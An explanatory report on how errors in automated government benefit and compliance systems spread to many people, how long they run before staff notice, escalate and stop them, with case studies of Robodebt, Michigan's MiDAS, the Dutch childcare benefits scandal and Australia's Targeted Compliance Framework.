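# Failure at Scale in Automated Public Services: Detecting Error Patterns Early and Escalating Them to Staff

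## How automated public services make decisions and who can step in

An automated public service is a government service in which software makes, proposes or triggers decisions about individuals. Tax offices, benefit agencies and licensing bodies run such services because they have far more cases than their staff could read. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the federal government's bills, uses the term "automated decision making" for any system that makes a decision, recommends one, writes a preliminary assessment or just helps to establish the facts (*Instructor Guidance Note*, 2026). For example, data-matching software helps to establish the facts by comparing the records that different bodies hold and flagging people whose entries disagree. One of the risks OPC lists is that automated systems can produce a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period.

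Agencies automated their decisions gradually. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change in the Netherlands. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with applicants directly and have wide room for judgement. Dutch student-grant officers, for example, once phoned students to ask how they were getting on, and gave women smaller grants on the assumption that they could sew their own clothes. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but they work through computer templates and decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the ordinary cases, and the key people are its designers. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people file each year.

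### One claim, from payroll to appeal

Ana, a hypothetical shop worker, claims a monthly benefit that falls as her wages rise. The system that handles her claim is modelled mostly on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes instructions to its staff.

Ana's employer must report her pay to the tax authority, HMRC, on or before payday. HMRC passes the reports to DWP in four files a day, the last at 9pm, according to CIPP (2021), the payroll profession's institute. The feed excludes the self-employed, staff of employers exempt from online reporting, and some employees on very low pay, who must all report their own earnings, according to DWP's *Real Time Information*. The data can be wrong from the start if an employer types the wrong figure, files late or reports expenses as wages. A typing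 error in Ana's pay affects only her, but a badly configured payroll package affects everyone paid through it.

The system then has to match the payroll entry to the right claim. It may attach a stranger's job to Ana, or fail to find hers. Two databases may also define the same word differently, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Australian guide for agencies, lists "spouse" and "income" as terms to define early. Agencies reuse one another's conclusions as well as their raw data. Zouridis and colleagues describe how this happens with Dutch child benefit. A municipality registers a birth, the record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, and the Bank's decision prompts a third body's computers to prepare a means-tested supplement. A mistake in the birth record can therefore reach the third body as an official fact.

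Universal Credit then applies a rule that counts whatever wages fall within an assessment period, which University of Bath's *Drowning Not Waving* describes as a fixed calendar month running from the date the claim started. Say Ana's period runs from the first to the last day of the month, and her employer pays on the first. In 2026, 1 November was a Sunday, so the employer paid on Friday 30 October. October now contains two wages and November none, and a rule that only added up each month's wages would treat Ana as earning twice her actual pay in October. The minister Stephen Timms told Parliament in April 2026 that DWP's system identifies and corrects most such cases automatically. He added that it misses a small number, usually because pay is irregular or employers report it in varying ways, and that staff must correct those by hand (Timms, 2026, *Universal Credit*).

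A coded rule can be wrong because a programmer misread the law, or become wrong when parliament amends the law and nobody updates the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on such a gap between law and software in August 2025, according to *AUSTRALIA*, a notice from the International Ombudsman Institute. The Ombudsman's guide recommends labelling each coded rule with the section of the Act behind it, so that whoever changes the section can find the code. It also recommends keeping old versions of the rules, since an agency may have to make a decision about a period when an earlier law applied.

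At this step, some agencies use a model trained on past cases, for instance to score claims for fraud risk. When jobs, pay patterns or the mix of claimants change, the model's scores can become less accurate even though nobody has changed the code, a problem engineers call drift.

Any of these faults can lead to an adverse decision, meaning a refusal, a suspension, a cut or a debt. Suppose Ana's employer changes payroll provider and her wages stop appearing in the feed. Under DWP's instructions, a first month without the expected earnings counts as a month of nil earnings, so her payment goes up. If nothing has arrived by the end of the second month, which staff call "double zero", DWP suspends the claim and her payments stop. It then asks Ana whether she had wages in those months. If she had wages in the first month, DWP treats that month's extra money as an overpayment, which becomes a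 debt.

If the letter explains the decision, it is often Ana's first chance to see that something is wrong. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight of American benefit systems, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) report that notices generally give confusing, contradictory or vague reasons. Sometimes there is no letter. Dutch child benefit, for example, changes when a child turns 6 and again at 12, but parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it.

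The payment run then pays everyone who is due, in one batch. A correction that misses the cut-off usually waits for the next run or needs a special payment, even if everyone agrees it is right. Deadlines also cause errors. Ana may send her payslips on time, and the software may still suspend her payments because no one opened the envelope before the deadline in its code.

The last step is an appeal to a tribunal. In April to June 2026, social security and child support cases were on average 37 weeks old when the British tribunal closed them, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* puts the average at 35 weeks in early 2026, up from 18 at the beginning of 2013. Claimants won 60% of the cases that the tribunal decided at a hearing (45% for Universal Credit). These percentages don't measure the software's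 error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of claimants and a tribunal may hear evidence that the agency never had.

### Rules, matching, models and agents

Ana's claim passed through data matching and then a fixed rule. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same facts until somebody edits it. A learned model gets its weights from past cases and usually produces a score or a category. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to look up records, draft a letter and change an entry over several steps. It may handle two similar cases differently, step by step, which makes its faults harder to trace to one wrong line of code. Many services combine these methods.

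Governments disagree about how much automated decision-making needs special rules. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) asks agencies to publish the types of automation they use, "from simple calculators to machine learning". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers rule-based systems, but it leaves out those that only automate a calculation or apply a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion is understandable because it spares agencies an impact assessment for every calculation, but an error in a calculation can underpay everyone it is applied to.

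Many of the best-documented failures involved no machine learning. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point to repeated failures of rule-based systems in American health coverage, food aid and unemployment insurance. They argue that such failures do more harm than officials misapplying the same rules by hand, and that their root cause is harder to find and their results are harder for people to contest. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025), a survey of large failures, opens with Australia's Robodebt, which used a faulty method of calculating debts, and includes the British Post Office's Horizon, a defective accounting system.

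The amount of human involvement does not depend on the type of software. The Canadian guide calls a decision fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system gives an officer information or a score, or decides one step in the process. British data protection law instead treats a decision as "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

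Staff who act on what the software flags provide a meaningful check only if they have some reason, and some time, to doubt the flag. Suppose a data match lists 500 people and an officer must send each of them a suspension letter. On paper, a person handled every case. But if the match rests on a shared error (one fault in a rule, data source or model that affects every case of the same kind), all 500 letters go out just as they would have without the officer.

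### Who can step in

Ana may well be the first to notice the error. Recipients can tell when a record is not their own, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note, while agency staff often cannot. But she sees only her own case and cannot tell whether the error is isolated.

A call handler may hear the same story from twenty people in Ana's position in a week, but can typically do little more than explain the decision, log the problem and pass it on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks that staff be able either to explain an automated decision or to point the customer to an escalation path. Escalation means passing a case, or a suspected pattern of cases, to someone with more authority or knowledge.

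Caseworkers see the file, and some can override the software's result with their own decision. DWP lets its staff set the payroll feed aside in exceptional circumstances: when the employer's information is unlikely to be accurate or timely, when an IT failure has blocked it, or when it looks incorrect or does not look like earnings. In a dispute, staff ask for payslips or bank statements, compare them with the feed, and refer any individual case they cannot resolve to a support team. DWP's instructions contain no step for a caseworker who suspects that a whole payroll provider's files are wrong, though DWP may well have other channels for that. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban see it as a general weakness that the staff best placed to spot a bad use of the software have little authority over the agency's wider practice.

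Operations managers see queues, totals and targets. They can reassign staff and, in some agencies, hold back a batch. They tend not to see whether the decisions are right, because management in a system-level bureaucracy checks production only "in the quantitative sense", according to Zouridis and colleagues. Engineers see the code and the logs and can change both, usually after someone else approves. Zouridis and colleagues call the system builders the new street-level bureaucrats, except that they never see an individual case.

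Senior officials can halt the service. In Australia, OPC tells officials that a provision authorising automated decisions must name, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. The law then usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own. That person is typically a minister or the head of a department, who may never have read one of the service's letters. Such provisions may also allow for substituted decisions, which override the computer's.

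Ombudsmen and auditors outside the agency can compare many complaints or files and demand explanations, but they usually make recommendations rather than binding orders. Courts can issue orders, but only once someone brings a case, and most claimants never do. In general, then, the people who can change the software are not the ones who encounter an error early, and they learn of it through reports from others.

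### Three delays, and what "real time" means

The duration of a shared error has three parts. Time to notice runs from the first wrong decision until someone recognises a pattern. Time to escalate runs from then until someone with the power to stop the process learns of it. Time to stop runs from that point until the agency stops issuing those wrong decisions.

In an invented example, a software update garbles one payroll provider's files, and the first wrong suspensions go out on 1 April. A call-centre team leader notices the pattern on 21 April, so the time to notice is 20 days. The warning passes through a help desk and two managers before reaching a director on 12 May, so the time to escalate is 21 days. The director orders a halt at once, and engineers complete it on 15 May, so the time to stop is three days. The wrong suspensions lasted 44 days, and a better alarm could not have shortened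 the last 24. Repaying the people affected takes additional time.

Universal Credit receives data files four times a day, but DWP calculates and pays each award once a month, so a new fault in the calculation may take weeks to show in anyone's bank account. A weekly payment run shortens that wait to days. Officials and researchers often describe Universal Credit as working in "real time", which is true of the incoming data. The description is fair compared with the older tax credits, which started from the previous year's income and generally caught up with changes at the end of the year.

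An agency can count its decisions, such as suspensions, on the day it makes them, but it learns reliably whether they were right much later, sometimes not until the following year. The tribunal figures are one example of this delay. Another is American food aid, where officials measure how accurately states decide who is eligible and for how much. The US Department of Agriculture announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025 on 24 June 2026, almost nine months after that year ended (USDA, 2026).

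An agency that stops an automated service must decide what to do with the claims in the meantime. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to plan for this with alerts that warn decision-makers, parts of the system that staff can turn off, and a manual fallback, in which trained officers do the software's work by hand. The safe state is the condition in which an agency leaves the service while it examines the fault, and the agency should choose it to do the least harm. A factory press is safe when it is off, but turning off a benefit may mean that Ana cannot pay her rent, so the better choice will often be to block new suspensions and keep paying the last amount that anyone trusted. Some of that money will go to people with no right to it, and the agency must later recover it or write it off. DWP does both when wage information is missing, paying through the first month and suspending payment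 after the second.

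## Why one error reaches many people

A hypothetical agency has 1,000 caseworkers who each decide 100 claims a month, for a total of 100,000. Each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the caseworkers make mistakes independently of one another. The agency then replaces them with one program. In most months the program gets every claim right, but in any given month there is a 5% chance that one error affects every claim of one kind, such as the 20,000 claims from people with two jobs.

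Both arrangements average 1,000 mistakes a month, so an auditor who looked only at average error rates would rate them equally. The caseworkers make between about 940 and 1,060 mistakes in 95 months out of 100, and a month with 2,000 is so improbable that nobody needs to plan for one. The program makes either no mistakes or 20,000 in any given month.

The difference comes from correlation, the tendency of errors to occur together, which statisticians write as ρ. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when decisions are always right or wrong together. If an agency makes n decisions and each has a probability p of being wrong, the typical distance of the total from its average (the standard deviation) is:

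√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

For the caseworkers, the standard deviation is about 31 mistakes when ρ is 0. If ρ rises to just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 995, and a month with 2,000 mistakes is no longer unusual.

Caseworkers also make some of the same errors as each other. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that people make correlated errors because they share a culture, biases and sources of information. One of their examples is that hiring managers tend to underrate candidates with a non-native accent. A badly worded circular sent to every benefit office would have a similar effect. People and software therefore differ in degree, and software is near the extreme because the same code runs on every case.

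### How long the error runs

A shared error goes on producing wrong decisions until somebody stops it. If it produces them at a steady rate, and each falls on a different person, then:

people harmed = wrong decisions per day × (time to notice + time to escalate + time to stop)

Suppose the garbled payroll files from the earlier example, where the three delays were 20, 21 and 3 days, caused 50 wrong suspensions a day.

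| Change | Calculation | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × (20 + 21 + 3) | 2,200 |
| Halve the time to notice | 50 × (10 + 21 + 3) | 1,700 |
| Halve the time to escalate | 50 × (20 + 10.5 + 3) | 1,675 |
| Halve the time to stop | 50 × (20 + 21 + 1.5) | 2,125 |
| Halve all three delays | 50 × (10 + 10.5 + 1.5) | 1,100 |
| Halve the error rate | 25 × (20 + 21 + 3) | 1,100 |

Halving a delay helps in proportion to its length, so an emergency switch that saves a day and a half achieves little here. Halving the error rate also makes the error harder to notice, which reduces the benefit of what looks like the best single measure. Suppose the team leader noticed the pattern only because 1,000 people had already lost their payments. At 25 people a day, reaching that number takes 40 days instead of 20. The total is then 25 × (40 + 21 + 3), or 1,600 people, which means that more than 40%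 of the expected benefit is lost.

Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System in September 2004 to handle health coverage, food stamps and welfare. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that if the system had failed less catastrophically, its wrong rules might have stayed hidden.

The formula counts people but doesn't measure how badly each one suffers, so a month without cancer treatment and a month's small underpayment both count as one.

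### Fewer people look at each case

Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could choose to give only a warning. If the driver got a ticket and refused to pay, a prosecutor considered the case afresh and could lower the fine or drop it, and after that the case went to a judge. Bovens and Zouridis describe the system that replaced this, in which cameras photographed number plates and a central collection agency's computers turned the files into fines. No official considered the circumstances unless the driver appealed. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might once have paid less, but the new law allowed no such reduction. At first the penalty notices didn't give the agency's telephone number, because the agency did not want drivers to contact it.

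Each of those officials had a separate chance to catch a mistake. An officer at the roadside might also have seen that the sign was down and stopped writing tickets, while a camera would go on photographing every car.

The system's designers made the remaining judgements. They chose the definitions, settled what vague terms meant and decided how one agency's records would feed another's. When Dutch officials automated student grants, the designers coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A grants officer with the same mistaken reading would have misjudged only the students on their own list, but in a system-level bureaucracy the designers' reading applies to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted parliament to review how agencies turn law into code, and agencies to publish their decision trees online for citizens to check.

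### Rules change when programmers code them

Citron explains why such misreadings are common. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, and programmers rarely know benefits law and prefer yes-or-no questions. For example, American law limits food stamps for unemployed adults without children to three months, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

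In Colorado, programmers coded more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One applied income and asset limits that were not in the law, which denied health coverage to women with breast or cervical cancer. Another gave food stamps to students who did not work the required hours. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalised its results. Arkansas later used software instead of nurses' home visits to decide how much care disabled people needed. The software cut an amputee's care hours because he had "no foot problems", according to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020).

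American agencies must usually publish general rules and invite comments on them, and must give notice and a chance for a hearing when they decide one person's case. Citron argues that automated systems bypass both safeguards. A programmer who miscodes a rule has in effect made a new one that nobody could comment on, and the person it harms gets a hearing about a single case, before an officer who tends to presume that the computer is right. Citron uses the term "technological due process" for safeguards meant to fill this gap, including better notices and closer checks on the quality of the code.

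Individual hearings also undervalue investigating an error that affects many people. American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone by weighing its cost against its benefit. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why the software cut a $2,000 benefit. The fee isn't justified for one claimant, but if the same fault hit 5,000 people, $10 million is at stake and the fee is small by comparison. A hearing about one claimant's benefit leaves the other 4,999 out of the calculation. *System Errors and Due Process*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that judges generally take cases one at a time and that agencies have little incentive to audit themselves.

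### Wrong data travels, and the person must disprove it

Shared data can also carry a mistake from one agency to others, as the faulty birth record did in the Dutch child benefit example. The US Federal Parent Locator Service compares records of child-support orders with a national database of new employees and reports matches to the states, which must then act quickly to collect. Citron found that it had matched parents who owed money with people who merely had the same name or a similar one. Once a state has a default judgment, it can take part of the person's wages, intercept tax refunds, revoke a driving licence and inform credit agencies. Correcting the original match does not automatically correct the records that other bodies now hold.

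Outdated data causes the same problem. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand, partly because the mistake was not "systematic". The Volokh Conspiracy post raises the question of how the justices could be sure of that.

People named in such records often have to prove the records wrong. One man whom the Locator Service had linked to a $206,000 debt needed a lawyer and more than two months to persuade a California district attorney's office that it had the wrong person. Michigan's unemployment software, MiDAS, treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and issued a finding against the person by default. According to Ng, it wrongly flagged more than 40,000 people for suspected fraud between 2013 and 2015. Gilman, a law professor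 at the University of Baltimore, calls the attitude behind such systems a "fraud-first presumption".

Shifting the burden of proof to the accused raises the number of wrong decisions and delays their discovery. An investigator who must gather evidence before accusing anyone can handle only so many cases a week, but software can issue more accusations with almost no extra work. If the agency treats silence as guilt, people who never got the letter, couldn't understand it or gave up (callers disputing Australia's Robodebt could spend eight hours on hold) appear in its statistics as confirmed fraud, which makes the software seem accurate.

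### Many agencies, one supplier

By 2007, 38 American states had hired contractors to build and oversee the computer systems for Medicaid, public health coverage for people on low incomes. Twenty of them had chosen the same company, EDS, which also designed the Colorado system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that agencies without the data or staff to build their own tools often buy one developed for a different population. One of its examples is a sepsis warning model that many American hospitals use. An outside evaluation found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

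Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. But systems from the same supplier don't always share the same errors. Colorado's own employees coded its benefit rules, so most of those 900 mistakes probably occurred only in Colorado. If EDS had reused the underlying engine it built elsewhere, a fault in that engine could have caused errors there too.

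Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally choose the algorithm but hire worse people, on average, than if both had used their own judgement. This happens because the firm hiring second takes the next name on the same list instead of getting a fresh opinion. The result shows that an independent second opinion can matter more than a modest gain in accuracy, though it doesn't transfer directly to benefits, because agencies don't compete for claimants.

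In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a measure that fits public services better. It divides the share of people whom every agency fails by the share whom every agency would fail if errors were independent. If two agencies each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, independent errors would leave 0.25% of people refused by both. If the two agencies wrongly refuse exactly the same people, 5% are refused by both and the measure is 20. In the experiments, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people more often. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

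Buying models from different suppliers may reduce shared errors less than an agency expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. In a simulation with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% would have got none.

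Running the same model several times helps even less. N opinions whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth roughly N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of AI agents running the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. An agency that asked ten copies of a model to check one another's decisions could expect a similarly small gain.

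Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excessive agreement between models depends on the researcher's baseline for independence and on which models and questions are compared. The 33% baseline in Kim and colleagues' test, for example, assumes that all the wrong answers are equally tempting, which isn't true of a trick question. Some of the agreement may therefore come from hard questions rather than similarities between the models. In either case, a claimant with an unusual case could get the same wrong answer from several systems.

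Hedden and Raghavan reject the best-known complaint about monoculture, that it shuts more people out. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whichever algorithms the employers use. They accept that this reasoning fails when everyone above a fixed score gets a place. Most benefits work that way because the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions to receive them. A wrong rule therefore increases the number of people refused. Their argument applies better to rationed help, such as a fixed number of housing vouchers.

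### Why a shared error can be easier to correct

Human administration is flawed too. Bovens and Zouridis describe a Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Nobody could have learned from a log how many students lost grants for reasons like that. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions became much more legally sound when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

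A fair test therefore compares an automated service with what the agency would otherwise do, which Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from earlier research. Colorado offers a rough version of that test. Its error rate for food stamp decisions was 2.93% before the new system and 7.42% a year after the launch, when the national rate was 5.48%. The comparison can't separate the effects of the software from the effects of how the state introduced it, after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties.

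The best argument for automation is that once someone finds an error, the agency can more easily find and correct every case it affected. If 1,000 caseworkers have made 1,000 scattered mistakes among 100,000 claims, the agency must reread all 100,000 files to find them all. If a program has misjudged everyone with two jobs, the agency can list them with one database query, prevent further cases with one change to the code, and pay the arrears in one batch. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm produces all the results. Colorado's programmers recorded their corrections in release notes, so Citron could count the wrong rules, which nobody could have done for the private habits of a thousand officials.

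The query works only if the agency has recorded which rule and which data produced each decision. Citron found that the Colorado and Texas systems kept no such record. Colorado's caseworkers, guided by 5,943 pages of official workarounds, had also been entering fictitious data to get round the system's faults. A later search of those records could easily have missed people or listed the wrong ones. Agencies also don't always correct an error quickly once it is discovered. Newspapers reported the wrongful refusals to cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers didn't fix the rule until March 2007. Back payments also come too late for some losses. In Michigan, 1,100 people whom the state had wrongly accused of fraud filed for bankruptcy.

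The three delays therefore strongly affect whether software does less harm than the people it replaced. Suppose caseworkers make ten scattered mistakes a day, or 3,650 a year, and nobody finds any of them. A program that makes no mistakes except for one shared error, affecting 50 people a day, reaches that total on day 73. If the agency stops the error sooner and repays everyone, the program is clearly better. Establishing whether agencies usually manage this requires measuring each delay in dated records of real failures.

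## What inquiries found in failures that ran for years

Inquiries can often date the three delays because they can demand emails, minutes and legal advice that agencies rarely publish. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt, whose overview chapter appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Robodebt and three other long failures have official records of this kind, and in all four the agency kept making wrong decisions for months or years after someone had warned it.

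### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had declared with the annual pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging gives the student $500 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, and so creates a debt. The Department of Human Services (DHS) then usually added a 10% penalty.

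DHS staff previously checked about 20,000 such files a year and asked employers for details. After pilots in 2015, DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, and the government eventually repaid about 381,000 people.

The first warning came in late 2014, before DHS had raised any debts this way. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. But DHS knew the main point by February 2015, when it told two ministers that DSS thought the law would have to change. The minister for social services agreed that the departments should work on that change. The proposal that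 reached Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

More warnings followed. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have expected to average the incomes of most of the rest. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, explained the flaw to the responsible minister in December 2016, while newspapers were reporting on many people who disputed their debts. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems people had using it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April that the system followed the law. When the Ombudsman had asked for DSS's earlier legal advice, DSS officials had sent the advice with a false explanation that DHS had since changed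 the process to address the concern.

Tribunal members also set aside debts because averaging could not prove what anyone had earned. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for DHS to correct the debts of those who had appealed and carry on averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 a law firm advised DSS in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

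Two people then took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, DHS recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on that basis.

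The government repaid $746 million and wrote off another $1.751 billion. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, one the DSS officers preparing the Cabinet submission and the other the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, because courts could not admit some of the key evidence.

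### MiDAS

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to make automatic fraud findings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked. When an employer's wage report did not fit a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer came, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the person wrote that they had made a mistake, because it could not assess intent. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and wages.

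One woman stopped claiming in June 2013. A questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and a year later the agency billed her for $34,475, including a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming.

The often-quoted figure that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from an early review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator, or about 44,000 in total. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but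 had not meant to deceive anyone, so the mistake was the fraud accusation and the penalty rather than the finding of overpayment.

While the agency was planning the system, a consulting firm, CSG, recommended that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner review them. But it also proposed spreading earnings evenly, much as Robodebt did, when neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable details, and it wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud.

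After the launch, the warnings came from claimants, their advocates and the judges who heard appeals. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings on appeal, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. But most accused people never reached a judge, and appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. The questionnaire did not state that failing to reply would count as fraud, and many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline.

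Claimants sued in federal court in spring 2015, and that August the agency stopped the automatic findings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made the change binding. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on a computer-identified discrepancy.

The state began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, but compensation took longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state. Three months later the two sides agreed on $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's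 *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than eight years after the agency had stopped the practice. A separate claim against two of the agency's supervisors failed when Chief Judge Sutton held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a contribution towards childcare in advance and checked their entitlement afterwards. It read the law as all or nothing, so a small flaw in the paperwork could be ruinous. A family that had received €10,000 but could not prove that it had paid the last €200 of its own share might have to repay the full €10,000. From 2013 the office also used a learned model to select applications for officials to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.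 The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

In 2014, the tax office stopped payments to a group of families who all used the same childminding agency, because it suspected fraud. By March 2017, parents had been objecting and appealing for years. That month, one of the office's own legal advisers wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Managers set the memo aside, and it did not become public until 2020. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about the same families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not a power play"), published in August 2017.

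Dutch officials had a defence that their Australian counterparts lacked, because the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had repeatedly upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Politicians were also demanding action against benefit fraud. The practice ended after the Council of State reversed its position on 23 October 2019 and told the tax office to consider whether the amount it reclaimed was proportionate. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021.

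### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australian job seekers must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks to keep their benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, as DHS is now called, makes the payments. At the last stage, a staff member decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the software cancels the benefit at once, and the person loses four weeks of payments.

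Until April 2022 the law required the government to cancel in these cases. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so staff had to consider whether cancellation was a suitable response, which it might not be for someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. Nobody changed the software or the instructions to staff, so the automatic cancellations continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these 985 cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but on average 16% of the people using the employment service.

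In April 2021, a year before the change, Services Australia read a draft of the bill, asked DEWR what removing "must" would mean, and said a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice, and Services Australia dropped the matter. Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the effect of the new wording. Nobody noticed the error until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else.

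DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request legal advice and received a draft in March 2024. The cancellations continued until the head of the department paused them on 4 July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but concluded that DEWR knew enough to stop once it had the draft. Two months before the discovery, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The Commission addressed this recommendation to DSS and Services Australia, not to DEWR, whose own draft took six months to finalise.

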